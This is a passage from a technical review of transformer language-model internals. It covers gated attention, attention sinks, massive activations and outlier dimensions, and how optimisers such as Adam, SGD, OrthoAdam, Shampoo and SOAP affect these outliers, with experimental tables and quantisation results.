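Two of their other experiments support this. Applying RMSNorm to each head's output, which adds a nonlinearity but almost no parameters, reduced perplexity to 5.847. They also trained a gate restricted to values between 0.5 and 1, so it could never come close to shutting a head off. Perplexity fell to 5.900, almost half of the full gain, yet the first token still received 45.1% of the attention and massive activations were nearly as large as before. A model can therefore get a good part of the benefit while keeping its outliers.

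The gains were also smaller in the dense 1.7-billion-parameter models, which use every parameter on every token. Qiu, Wang and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward blocks in these models to keep the number of parameters equal. After 3.5 trillion training tokens, the gate lowered perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130 and raised the MMLU score from 59.10 to 59.61.

Other groups have found small gains or none. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity was 10.1 both without a gate and with a per-head gate, and 10.0 with a per-element gate. *LT2* (2026) tested a per-head gate in three kinds of looped transformer, which run the same layers several times. With 1.3 billion parameters and the same training budget, all three improved slightly.

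Qiu, Wang and colleagues put the extra computing time for the gate below 2%. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes that the additional linear layer also uses memory during training, and reports that other ways of dealing with sinks reach a comparable training loss.

### Stability and long texts

The gate made training more stable. In a 48-layer version of the dense model, trained on 1 trillion tokens, the ungated model reached a perplexity of 7.363 at a learning rate of 0.0053 and diverged at 0.008. The gated model reached 7.101 and 7.078 at the same two rates. In shorter runs of 400 billion tokens, the ungated model trained at 0.008 but ended with a perplexity of 9.195, while the gated model reached 7.325. The gated model did slightly better at half that learning rate, reaching 7.288, so a higher rate doesn't always help even when training remains stable.

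Qiu, Wang and colleagues suggest that smaller activations may explain the stability, because large values cause bigger rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic. They also tried to keep activations small more directly, by clipping the output of every block to between −300 and 300, or −100 and 100, before adding it to the residual stream. Training at a learning rate of 0.008 still had convergence problems, so large values in the residual stream can't be the only cause of the instability.

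The models with and without the gate differed most on long texts. The team further trained the dense models, which had already seen 3.5 trillion tokens, on sequences of 32,000 tokens and tested them on RULER, a set of long-text retrieval and reasoning tasks. At 32,000 tokens the two models scored about the same, 79.5 without the gate and 79.8 with it. The team then extended both models to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, which rescales the position encoding.

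| Text length (tokens) | No gate, after extension | Gate, after extension |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 32,000 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000 | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 | 31.7 | 58.8 |

The ungated model performed much worse after the extension, even at 32,000 tokens, which it had handled well before. Qiu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation, but they hypothesise that this model uses attention sinks to control how much each head outputs, and that the sinks stop working properly when the position encoding changes. A gate doesn't depend on the position encoding in this way. The two models' equal scores before the extension suggest that sinks do little harm at the lengths a model has trained on.

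### Massive activations can fall while the sink remains

Qiu, Wang and colleagues also measured sinks and massive activations in the 15-billion-parameter variants. The "largest activation" below is the largest value in each layer's output, averaged over the layers.

| Gate | Average gate value | Largest activation | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,053 | 46.7% |
| Head outputs, per element | 0.12 | 94 | 4.8% |
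| Head outputs, per head | 0.17 | 98 | 7.3% |
| Head outputs, shared by all heads | 0.27 | 286 | 30.1% |
| Values, per element | 0.22 | 125 | 29.7% |
| Head outputs, same for every input | 0.34 | 471 | 36.4% |
| Head outputs, limited to 0.5–1 | 0.65 | 892 | 45.1% |

The gate on the values is the most informative case. It reduced the largest activation by 88%, almost as much as the best gate did, but the first token still got nearly 30% of the attention. The two gates enter the calculation differently. For the current token i, with attention weights aᵢⱼ on the tokens j up to and including it, the head's output is

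gate on the output: gᵢ · Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

gate on the values: Σⱼ aᵢⱼ gⱼ vⱼ

An output gate gᵢ depends on the current token, so it can switch the head off at that token. A value gate gⱼ depends on the token that receives the attention and is the same for every later token. It can make the first token's value vector close to zero, but the head must still send its attention to that token whenever it should output nothing, so a sink remains useful.

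Qiu, Wang and colleagues conclude that attention sinks don't require massive activations. The two could still be related, since attention on the first token fell by more than a third with the value gate. But a gate can change training in many ways besides its effect on activations.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues provide stronger evidence by suppressing large activations and attention sinks separately. Their ordinary 7-billion-parameter model had a largest activation of 3,818 and a sink ratio, a measure of how common sinks are across heads, of 46.0%. Normalising each block's output as well as its input lowered the largest activation to 520 but barely changed the sink ratio, which was 44.7%. In another run, they computed the training loss only at positions from 1,024 to 4,096, so the model was never trained to predict from short contexts. The sink ratio dropped to 13.0%, but the largest activation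 rose to 38,470. Perplexity stayed at 10.1.

The gate experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues agree well with the Qwen results. Per-head and per-element gates reduced the sink ratio to about 5% and the largest activation to about 200. The sink ratio stayed above 40% with gates that didn't depend on the input, and at 31% with a single gate value per token shared by all heads. So a gate replaces the sink only if it can vary with the current context and between heads. The researchers infer that the sink itself is a kind of gate, which models learn because the architecture lacks one.

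### Why massive activations form at all

If sinks can exist without massive activations, ordinary models must develop both for some reason other than necessity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that normalisation turns a vector with a few enormous coordinates into nearly the same vector, whatever the token. This gives the first token a stable key that attention heads can easily pick out. Sinks form easily this way, but models develop them by other means when the architecture prevents it.

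*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that attention sinks cause massive activations, rather than the reverse. During training, every token that attends to the first token adds a gradient to the first token's value vector, in proportion to the attention weight. In a text of 4,096 tokens, if the first token receives 46.7% of the attention, the weights on it sum to about 1,900, while the weights on any other token sum to about 0.5 on average. The first token can therefore receive very large gradients. In the backward pass, RMSNorm divides the gradient by the size of its input, so making the first token's vector 1,000 times larger makes the gradient about 1,000 times smaller. On this account, massive activations grow because they reduce the gradients from sinks that reach the residual stream.

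The value gate fits this second explanation better. A gate near zero weakens the gradient through the first token's value vector, so the model no longer needs a huge activation to weaken it, and the sink can stay. If massive activations existed only to give the first token a recognisable key, it isn't clear why gating the values would remove most of them. However, the gradient explanation doesn't easily account for the long-context run, where the model had far fewer sinks but activations ten times larger, so neither explanation covers all the results.

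Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, extend the gradient argument to the gate on head outputs. They show that the gate also weakens the gradients reaching the sink's value vector, if the gradients from later layers stay the same. They compared attention outputs before and after the gate in a gated Qwen model with about 1 billion parameters. Patterns across tokens that closely followed the attention on sink tokens kept 74% of their standardised variance, while other patterns kept 94.5%. When they averaged the gate over its elements, the figures were 95.7% and 99.0%, so this selectivity depends mostly on having a separate gate value for each element. The selectivity probably isn't essential for removing sinks, because models trained with only one gate value per head lose them almost as completely.

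### Which released models use gates or learned sinks

The learned sinks in OpenAI's gpt-oss models look like a different remedy, but mathematically they are a restricted kind of gate. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) gives the proof, which takes one line. Write Z for the ordinary softmax denominator, Σₖ exp(sₖ), and b for the learned number. Then

exp(sⱼ) / (Z + exp(b)) = [exp(sⱼ) / Z] · sigmoid(ln Z − b)

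The first factor is the ordinary attention weight, and the second is a gate with one value per head. If ln Z is 5 below b, the gate lets through only 0.7% of the output. This gate responds only to the head's attention scores, whereas the Qwen gate has its own weights and can respond to anything in the token's vector. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) argues that an ordinary first-token sink also acts as a gate. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the attention it receives reduces the head's output.

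Gated attention spread quickly during 2026. The counts here come from the fact sheets on open-weight models in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. Of the ten models dated January or February 2026, two have gated attention: Arcee AI's Trinity Large and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Of the eleven dated November, eight have it, although some of them are updates of earlier models. Several developers added a gate in a new generation of their models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 has no gate, but Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro do. Ant Group added one in Ling 3.0, and Tencent added one in Hy4. Meta, StepFun and Poolside also released gated models in 2026. The sheets list no gate for GLM-5, Google's Gemma 4, MiniMax M3 or Mistral's trillion-parameter model.

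Learned sinks are rarer. Raschka lists them for a coding model that a company called Recursive released in October. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) also describes them, but the sheets for the later MiMo-V2.5 models, which build on the same design, don't mention them. A feature's absence from a sheet is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. Most sheets don't specify whether a gate works per head or per element.

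Developers disagree about whether learned sinks help. According to the MiMo report, they dramatically improved models in which most layers attend only to a short window of recent tokens. In a test described in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the learned sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity didn't consistently improve, and MiniMax left the feature out. The results may differ because heads in MiniMax's test could still attend to the first token. A head with a short window can't do so once the text is longer than the window, so it has more use for a substitute.

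### Outlier dimensions remain

Qiu, Huang and colleagues, an overlapping Qwen team, compared four released models in January 2026. They ran the same texts through each one, recorded its attention maps and residual stream, and averaged both across layers.

| Model | Attention | Sink on first token | Massive activations | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Softmax | Yes | Yes, above 1,000 | Yes |
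| DeepSeek-V3 | Softmax | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Gated | Weaker | No, maximum 38.5 | Yes |
| gpt-oss | Learned sinks | No | None on real tokens | Yes |

The entry for massive activations in gpt-oss conflicts with Chen, Tian and colleagues' measurement of gpt-oss-20b. According to the last column, all four models have outlier dimensions, whether or not the developers changed the attention mechanism.

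The four models differ in many ways besides attention sinks, so the table can't show what caused each difference. Qwen3-Next, for example, uses softmax attention in only a quarter of its layers. The other layers use linear attention, which has no softmax. Qiu, Huang and colleagues compared these kinds of attention by training 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. The largest activation was 6,000 with softmax attention in every layer, 1,800 with the same kind of mixture as Qwen3-Next, and 510 with linear attention alone. So the very low maximum in Qwen3-Next can't all be due to its gate.

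In the same experiments, adding a gate to the model with softmax in every layer lowered the largest activation only from 6,000 to 2,800, and adding one to the mixed model lowered it from 1,800 to 1,100. These figures are peaks across the whole network, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier Qwen study, where an average over layers fell proportionally much further, from 1,053 to 94.

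Outlier dimensions can account for much of the large activations that remain after attention is changed. In a gated model with 24.6 billion parameters, activations still peaked at 1,960, and coordinate 304 was consistently larger than the others across tokens. A gate removes the need for extreme values at sink tokens, but it doesn't stop one coordinate from being large on almost every token.

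## Why would the Adam optimiser produce outliers in fixed coordinates?

Outlier dimensions still appear after changes to attention, so attention cannot be their only cause. The main suspected cause is Adam, which scales the update to each parameter separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. In small experiments, models trained by plain gradient descent show no privileged basis. It is much less clear why this difference would produce a few very large coordinates rather than some other pattern.

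### Rotating a problem with two parameters

Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, call an optimiser rotation-equivariant if rotating the loss function and the starting point together rotates the whole training path with them. Gradient descent has this property and Adam does not, as a model with two parameters and the following loss shows:

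L(x, y) = ½(10x² + y²)

At the point (1, 1), the loss is 5.5 and the gradient is (10, 1). With a learning rate of 0.05, gradient descent moves to (0.5, 0.95).

If we rotate everything by 45 degrees, the starting point becomes (0, 1.414) and the gradient becomes (6.36, 7.78). Gradient descent then moves to (−0.318, 1.025). Rotating that point back gives (0.5, 0.95), the same point as before.

At Adam's first step, its running averages contain only one gradient. After the correction for starting at zero, m̂ = g and v̂ = g², so each parameter moves by the full learning rate, against the sign of its gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, Adam moves from (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.9) in the original problem. In the rotated problem, it moves from (0, 1.414) to (−0.1, 1.314), which is (0.859, 1) in the original coordinates. So Adam changes both parameters equally in the first case and only x in the second.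 The losses after this step are 4.46 and 4.19.

The general argument for gradient descent is short. If R is a rotation and g is the gradient at w, the rotated loss has the gradient Rg at Rw, and

Rw − ηRg = R(w − ηg)

The same holds at every later step. It also holds with momentum, because the average of rotated gradients is the rotated average.

In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) attributes Adam's dependence on the coordinate basis to its squaring of each gradient element, which doesn't commute with rotation. For example, squaring the elements of (10, 1) and then rotating by 45° gives (70.0, 71.4), while rotating first and then squaring gives (40.5, 60.5).

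Although Adam depends on the choice of axes, reordering them or flipping their signs makes no difference to it, so it has no built-in preference for one coordinate over another. Which coordinates become large should then depend on chance, and this fits the different outlier positions in the two copies of BERT-base. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) found the same for massive activations in Pythia, a family of open models with many published checkpoints. Three training runs of the 410-million-parameter version, with different random seeds, had no overlap among their three largest coordinates at the sink token.

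Singh also tested rotation in real transformers. A head's attention scores depend only on the product of its query and key matrices, so one can rotate both without changing what the model computes. Singh trained pairs of models that differed only by such rotations. With gradient descent, the two models stayed the same apart from rounding errors. With Adam, they separated at the first step, about 10,000 times further than two models whose starting weights differed by a tiny random amount. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

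### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

Adam is not the only part of training that depends on the axes. Elhage and colleagues tested two other suspects in their 200-million-parameter model.

LayerNorm was one possible cause. Replacing it with single-scale RMSNorm, which doesn't depend on the axes, did not remove the heavy tails and, if anything, made them slightly heavier. The model performed just as well. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) found large outliers with every kind of normalisation tested. The version with no learned scales had the highest kurtosis.

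These results rule out LayerNorm's dependence on the axes as the cause, but normalisation may still contribute in another way. Bobby He and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with AdamW, the usual version of Adam. The ordinary pre-norm model's kurtosis rose above 600. The other model used different methods to keep training stable in place of normalisation layers, and its kurtosis stayed below 10 with about the same loss. They average each coordinate's size over many tokens before computing kurtosis, so their measure has a minimum of 1 and isn't directly comparable with the per-token version. They attribute extreme outliers to the combination of pre-norm layers and Adam's separate scaling of each parameter's updates.

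The other possible cause was rounding. Computers store activations with limited precision, so adding a small number to a large one can lose the small one entirely. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, numbers near 1,000 are 0.5 apart, so 1,000 + 0.2 is still 1,000. A model might therefore perform better if large and small features were in separate coordinates.

To test whether a trained model needs its original axes for numerical reasons, Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated its residual stream and adjusted its matrices to match. If it did need them, its predictions should have got worse. The loss was about 3.02 nats before the rotation and rose on average by far less than the difference between two training runs with different seeds. A trained model can therefore run about as well without outliers in fixed coordinates, although the large components remain along directions that no longer line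 up with the axes.

### Training in rotated coordinates

Rounding might still matter during training, because gradients also vary over many orders of magnitude. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two models with fixed random rotations. In the "shared rotation" model, every block multiplies the residual stream by the same rotation R before reading it, and multiplies its output by the inverse of R before adding it back. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write has its own random rotation.

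| Model | Loss | Kurtosis of the residual stream | Vectors entering the feed-forward matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Baseline | Far above 3 | Heavy tails |
| Shared rotation | Same | Almost exactly 3 | Heavy tails, much like the baseline |
| Independent rotations | Same | Almost exactly 3 | Slight tails, mostly in early layers |

The shared rotation R separates the coordinates in which the computer stores the residual stream from those in which the blocks calculate, which are normally the same. If the stored stream is h, each block applies its weights W to h′ = Rh and in effect adds its usual output to h′. With single-scale normalisation and exact arithmetic, h′ is therefore the residual stream of an ordinary transformer, and Adam updates the weights just as it would in one. The outliers appeared in h′, whose coordinates match the rows and columns of the weight matrices, whereas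 rounding in the stored stream should have produced them in h.

Adam's dependence on the axes isn't enough by itself to produce large outliers. In the model with independent rotations for each layer, Adam still scales every parameter separately, yet the outliers almost disappear. Elhage and colleagues conclude that one layer can have only a small effect, and that large outliers emerge when all the layers use the same coordinates and reinforce one another.

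Both rotated models reached the same loss as the baseline, within noise, after about a billion tokens. Large values in fixed coordinates therefore seem to be a side effect of training and not something the model needs in order to learn.

Maes and colleagues' results agree only in part with Elhage and colleagues' on whether Adam benefits from the usual coordinates. Maes and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 while applying Adam in randomly rotated coordinates. Mixing all the model's parameters together slowed training by 16%, and by 96% in a small vision transformer. Rotating only the weights that lead into each neuron did not slow training, but rotating the weights that leave each neuron slowed it somewhat. Elhage and colleagues' rotations mix incoming weights in the matrices that read from the residual stream and outgoing weights in the matrices that write to it.

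Elhage and colleagues attributed the outliers to Adam by elimination, because it was the strongest remaining operation that depends on the coordinate axes. They called this conclusion provisional and said that an unidentified mechanism might also contribute. They did not train a model with another optimiser.

### Training with and without Adam

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Caples and Neuhaus reported the missing comparison between Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches of text. They trained one copy of a 12-million-parameter transformer with Adam and another with SGD plus momentum. Both copies were trained on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories simple enough for a very small model to learn to write coherent ones. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which was practical only because a run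 with Adam takes less than 15 minutes on one high-end chip.

They measured excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3. It rose above 100 during training with Adam but stayed at about zero with SGD. SGD took many more steps, so shorter training can't explain the difference. Kaul and colleagues saw the same contrast in larger GPT-2-style models, with a kurtosis of 140 for Adam and about 3 for SGD.

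The seven comments under the post contain questions but no serious objection. One reader asked what would happen if a model trained with Adam continued training with SGD. The reply was a guess that the privileged basis would persist, because SGD does not work against features that line up with the axes. It has no preference for such features, and a random direction almost never lies along an axis. Another reader asked whether the result would hold for AdEMAMix, a newer optimiser, and was told that it would, because AdEMAMix also works on each element separately. A third suggested layer normalisation as a remedy and got no reply, but the models in Elhage and colleagues' experiments developed outliers even though they had normalisation layers.

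Caples and Neuhaus's result, which they call conclusive, is strong evidence that Adam aligns large components with the coordinate axes, at least in small models, but weaker evidence that SGD avoids large components. Initial weights are usually Gaussian, and a rotated Gaussian matrix is just as likely as the original. Because SGD is rotation-equivariant, every rotated version of the trained model is then equally likely. If the model had one dominant direction, that direction would almost certainly be spread across many coordinates, and kurtosis would still be close to 3. Caples and Neuhaus compared the models only by kurtosis, so we can't tell from their results whether the SGD model had such a direction.

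He et al. weakened Adam's per-parameter scaling by raising ε, the constant in the denominator of the update. When ε is much larger than √v̂, the denominator is nearly the same for every parameter, and Adam becomes almost the same as gradient descent with momentum. In their 7-billion-parameter pre-norm model, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ lowered peak kurtosis from above 600 to below 10, but made training much slower. This result supports the view that scaling each parameter separately contributes to outliers, and it comes from a far larger model than those in the SGD experiments.

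### Why a few coordinates become so large

Adam's formula alone might suggest that it would spread large features over many coordinates rather than produce outliers. In the two-parameter example, one gradient element is ten times the other, but Adam changes both parameters by the same amount. In Adam's first step, all the changes have the same size, so their kurtosis is about 1 if positive and negative changes are equally common, well below the Gaussian value of 3. The first step is also longest when the gradient is spread out. For a gradient of fixed length, the step is √1,280, or about 36, times as long when the gradient is spread evenly over 1,280 coordinates as when it lies along one axis.

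Adam's later steps depend on how consistent each parameter's gradient is. Suppose one parameter has a gradient of 0.001 at every step, while another's alternates between 1 and −1. Adam moves the first by the full learning rate every time. It moves the second back and forth by about 5% of the learning rate, with no net progress. A weak but persistent gradient can therefore build up a large weight. Plain gradient descent at the same learning rate would take 1,000 times as long to do this.

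McClendon and colleagues found evidence of this effect for massive activations in Pythia. AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Per unit of learning rate, the decay was 0.01, while the raw gradients pushed the weights behind the large coordinates to grow by only about 0.0001, too little to offset the decay. After Adam's scaling, however, the push towards growth exceeded the decay for the large coordinates as a group but stayed near zero for randomly chosen coordinates.

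They also varied weight decay in a 51-million-parameter model. The largest activation normally peaked and then levelled off or shrank, but without weight decay it didn't peak during the run. The peak height was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the decay rate, so quadrupling λ roughly halved the peak.

The growth also continues partly because later layers don't correct it. In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) examined four models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters. The matrices that read from the residual stream mostly had unusually small weights for massive coordinates, but the matrices that write to it did not. Blocks therefore keep adding to these coordinates largely regardless of how large the values already are. In a 1.28-billion-parameter model, the feed-forward blocks had distinctively small reading weights for the future massive coordinates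 after 2,300 training steps, but didn't amplify those coordinates strongly until 4,500 steps.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then calculated what one more AdamW step would do to a trained model. The step would enlarge the massive activations in every layer, mainly because of the gradient averages Adam had stored from earlier steps. The newest gradient would have much less effect, and weight decay would shrink the activations. This is an estimate for a single step, but it agrees with McClendon and colleagues' finding that Adam's scaling keeps the values large.

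Kurtosis growth depends on the size of Adam's steps as well as their direction. He et al. found that lower learning rates produced smaller outliers, in some cases without slowing training. They split the change in kurtosis at each step into terms proportional to the learning rate, its square and higher powers. Most of the increase came from the higher powers, which shrink fastest when the learning rate falls.

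None of this explains why so few coordinates end up dominating. In Pythia-410m, the three that came to dominate were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, their share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% to 99%, as other large coordinates shrank. McClendon and colleagues looked for a predictor of which coordinates would stay large, but the push towards growth was about as strong for those that later collapsed, and they describe the selection as unresolved. They also measured massive activations at the sink token, and whether the same process produces coordinates that are large on almost every token remains untested.

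## Can an optimiser avoid outliers and still train as fast as Adam?

Several optimisers can train language models about as well as Adam without producing large outliers, at least at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. None reliably prevents outliers by itself, because ordinary softmax, normalisation layers with one scale per coordinate, or an embedding table that Adam still updates can each bring them back. The optimisers differ greatly in the computing resources they need. Muon comes closest to Adam in speed and uses less memory.

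### OrthoAdam

Kaul and colleagues wanted an optimiser with Adam's speed and the low kurtosis of SGD. Their answer, OrthoAdam, runs Adam in different coordinates from those of the model. Before training, it draws a random rotation matrix Q for each set of weights, and Q then stays fixed. Every training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient g as usual.
2. Rotate it: ḡ = Qg.
3. Update Adam's two running averages from ḡ, and compute Adam's step from them: s̄ = m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).
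4. Rotate the step back, s = Qᵀs̄, and subtract ηs from the weights.

The rotations exist only inside the optimiser, so the finished model runs like any other.

In the earlier example with two parameters, Adam changed both equally in the original axes, but only the first in axes turned by 45 degrees. If Q is that rotation, OrthoAdam changes only the first parameter, even though the model keeps its original axes. OrthoAdam therefore still has preferred axes, but they differ from Adam's. This should be enough to prevent outliers, because random axes almost never line up with the residual stream's coordinates. Each set of weights also has its own Q, so the layers don't share preferred axes and can't reinforce one another.

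Kaul and colleagues checked part of this explanation in an ordinary model with 130 million parameters. In coordinates where a feed-forward block's output weights were unusually large, Adam's running average of squared gradients was unusually small, which makes Adam's steps larger. In a model with OrthoAdam and softmax-1 (softmax with 1 added to the denominator), the averages and the weights were much more even across coordinates.

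### OrthoAdam with and without softmax-1

Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models of four sizes and one Llama-style model on web text, in sequences of 256 tokens. They trained the 350-million-parameter models on 126 billion tokens and the 1.4-billion-parameter models on 79 billion. The table lists kurtosis at the first token, where massive activations usually occur, separately from kurtosis at the other tokens.

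| Model | Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 60M | No | No | 31.9 | 314 | 77.9 |
| | Yes | No | 31.6 | 106 | 81.4 |
| | No | Yes | 32.4 | 261 | 10.6 |
| | Yes | Yes | 31.8 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-2, 130M | No | No | 22.9 | 515 | 142 |
| | Yes | No | 22.7 | 175 | 144 |
| | No | Yes | 23.1 | 446 | 20.2 |
| | Yes | Yes | 22.8 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
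| GPT-2, 350M | No | No | 16.4 | 820 | 162 |
| | Yes | Yes | 16.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| GPT-2, 1.4B | No | No | 13.4 | 1,656 | 352 |
| | Yes | Yes | 13.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama, 130M | No | No | 17.4 | 435 | 170 |
| | Yes | No | 17.2 | 208 | 181 |
| | No | Yes | 17.4 | 436 | 170 |
| | Yes | Yes | 17.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

Perplexity was 0.1 lower with OrthoAdam and softmax-1 together than with neither in all five models, so removing the outliers did not hurt performance by this measure. OrthoAdam without softmax-1 did slightly worse than Adam in the two small GPT-2-style models.

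In those two models, softmax-1 lowered kurtosis mostly at the first token, and OrthoAdam lowered it mostly at the others. This fits the idea that attention causes massive activations while the optimiser causes outlier dimensions. Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention to the first token and outlier activations are unrelated problems with separate solutions. The Llama-style model fits this less well. OrthoAdam alone changed almost nothing in it, but adding OrthoAdam to softmax-1 lowered kurtosis at the other tokens from 181 to 6.9. At least in that model, the effects of the two changes depend on each other.

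The modified models were much easier to quantise. Under the coarsest 8-bit scheme tested, the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose from 13.4 to 45.1, while the modified model's rose by only 0.1. Storing just the weights in 4 bits raised the ordinary model's perplexity to 3,578 and the modified model's to 13.6. Kurtosis also stayed low, at about 3.0, after a modified 130-million-parameter model was fine-tuned on instructions.

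The vectors in the modified 350-million-parameter model were still long, even though their kurtosis was near 3. Their largest coordinate at tokens after the first averaged 333. The largest of 1,024 roughly Gaussian values is typically about 3.4 times their standard deviation, which implies a standard deviation of about 98 and a vector length of about 3,100. The ordinary model's largest coordinate averaged 3,801, so its vectors were at least that long. The largest coordinate therefore fell by 91%, but part of that fall came from spreading the length over more coordinates. At 1.4 billion parameters the vectors did become much shorter, from at least 7,051 to about 1,700. Neither calculation shows whether one direction still dominates.

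### What OrthoAdam needs in order to work

Kaul and colleagues also changed one component at a time in the 130-million-parameter GPT-2-style model, using shorter training runs of 5 billion tokens. All the models below lack biases in their linear layers.

| Optimiser | Normalisation | Softmax-1 | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | LayerNorm | No | 26.9 | 264 |
| Adam | LayerNorm | Yes | 26.5 | 245 |
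| Adam | RMSNorm, scale per coordinate | Yes | 26.6 | 230 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, single scale | Yes | 26.6 | 140 |
| RMSProp | RMSNorm, single scale | Yes | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as long | RMSNorm, single scale | Yes | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times as long | RMSNorm, single scale | Yes | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single scale | Yes | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single scale | No | 27.3 | 323 |
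| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, scale per coordinate | Yes | 26.7 | 381 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | Yes | 26.6 | 188 |

OrthoAdam lowered kurtosis to 3.0 only when combined with softmax-1 and single-scale RMSNorm. Kurtosis was at least 188 when either was missing. When RMSNorm had one scale per coordinate, kurtosis was higher with OrthoAdam (381) than with Adam (230).

The normalisation scales probably matter because they act on the model's own coordinates. Even if the optimiser rotates gradients internally, a normalisation layer can still multiply coordinate 7 by a large number and coordinate 8 by a small one, which can lead the rest of the network to treat the two differently.

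The kurtosis of 323 in the shorter run without softmax-1 may reflect massive activations at the first token more than outlier dimensions. This experiment has one kurtosis figure per model, while the longer runs have separate figures for the first token and the rest. In the longer run with OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax, kurtosis was 446 at the first token and 20 elsewhere.

SGD with momentum reached a lower perplexity than Adam, but it had eight times as much training. Adam would presumably have improved with that much training too, so SGD avoids outliers here but takes much longer to train. Momentum also seems essential, because SGD without it was far behind even after the longer run.

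OrthoAdam's overhead is small by comparison. Together with softmax-1, it slowed training from 7.5 to 6.0 steps per second at 130 million parameters and from 3.3 to 3.0 at 350 million. At 1.4 billion parameters, the modified model trained slightly faster, which is probably measurement noise, and used 65.0 gigabytes of memory, up from 61.9.

### Shampoo and SOAP learn their rotations

OrthoAdam picks its axes at random. Shampoo and SOAP, two older optimisers that people developed for faster training, derive them from the gradients. For a weight matrix with gradient G, Shampoo accumulates two square matrices during training:

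A ← A + GGᵀ

B ← B + GᵀG

The matrix A describes which combinations of the weight matrix's rows tend to have large gradients, and B does the same for its columns. Shampoo's step is A^(−1/4) G B^(−1/4), which shrinks the gradient G along directions where it has usually been large. Adam does something similar, but only along the coordinate axes.

SOAP runs Adam along new axes, the eigenvectors of A and B, which are the directions those matrices stretch without turning. It rotates the gradient into these axes, takes an Adam step and rotates the step back. Shampoo closely resembles the same procedure with AdaFactor, an optimiser related to Adam that needs less memory, in place of Adam.

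The axes are computed from the gradients, so they rotate when the gradients do. If R rotates the gradient G to RG, then A becomes RARᵀ and its eigenvectors rotate by R. The gradient therefore has the same coordinates in the new axes as it had in the old ones, and the final step is R times the original step. SOAP and Shampoo are rotation-equivariant in this sense, although both treat directions separately.

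He et al. tested how rotation affects outliers in a 130-million-parameter model. They compared AdamW with SOAP, its rotated counterpart, and AdaFactor with a rotated version of AdaFactor. Rotation greatly reduced outliers in both pairs, so the reduction doesn't depend on the details of the method used in the rotated coordinates.

### Replacing the normalisation layers

He and colleagues combined SOAP with a change to the architecture, which they call the Outlier Protected block. It has no normalisation layers before attention and feed-forward blocks, and it replaces their benefits with three measures:

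- It multiplies each block's output by a small factor, on the order of 1 divided by the square root of the number of layers, before adding it to the residual stream.
- It limits the attention scores, usually by normalising queries and keys, so that heads don't concentrate all their attention on one token early in training and destabilise it.
- Optionally, it rescales the input to the feed-forward block's nonlinear function.

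With AdamW, models built from this block matched ordinary ones. At 100 million parameters, their perplexity was 18.9, compared with 19.1 for the ordinary model. Both kinds of model reached 16.2 at 320 million parameters and 13.9 at 1.2 billion. In a longer run with 1.2 billion parameters and 90 billion tokens, the loss stayed close to the ordinary model's, while kurtosis was at least ten times lower throughout.

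He and colleagues connect outliers to another property of deep networks, the tendency of different tokens to end up with similar vectors. Suppose all the token vectors have the same length, scaled so that the average squared coordinate is 1. Write cᵢⱼ for the average product of coordinates i and j over all tokens. With their version of kurtosis, which averages over tokens first, the following holds exactly:

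kurtosis + (1/d) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ cᵢⱼ² = d · (average squared cosine between tokens)

If 768-dimensional tokens become identical, the right side equals 768. Kurtosis is 768 and the second term is zero if the shared vector lies along one coordinate, but they are 1 and 767 if it is spread evenly over the coordinates. So very similar tokens require either outliers or strong correlations between coordinates.

In models trained with AdamW, outliers and token similarity rose together. At 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the highest kurtosis (above 1,000) also had the most similar tokens, with an average cosine similarity above 0.8. He and colleagues note that this link depends on whether the optimiser treats coordinates separately. A rotated optimiser could lower kurtosis while correlations between dimensions rise to compensate, leaving the tokens just as similar.

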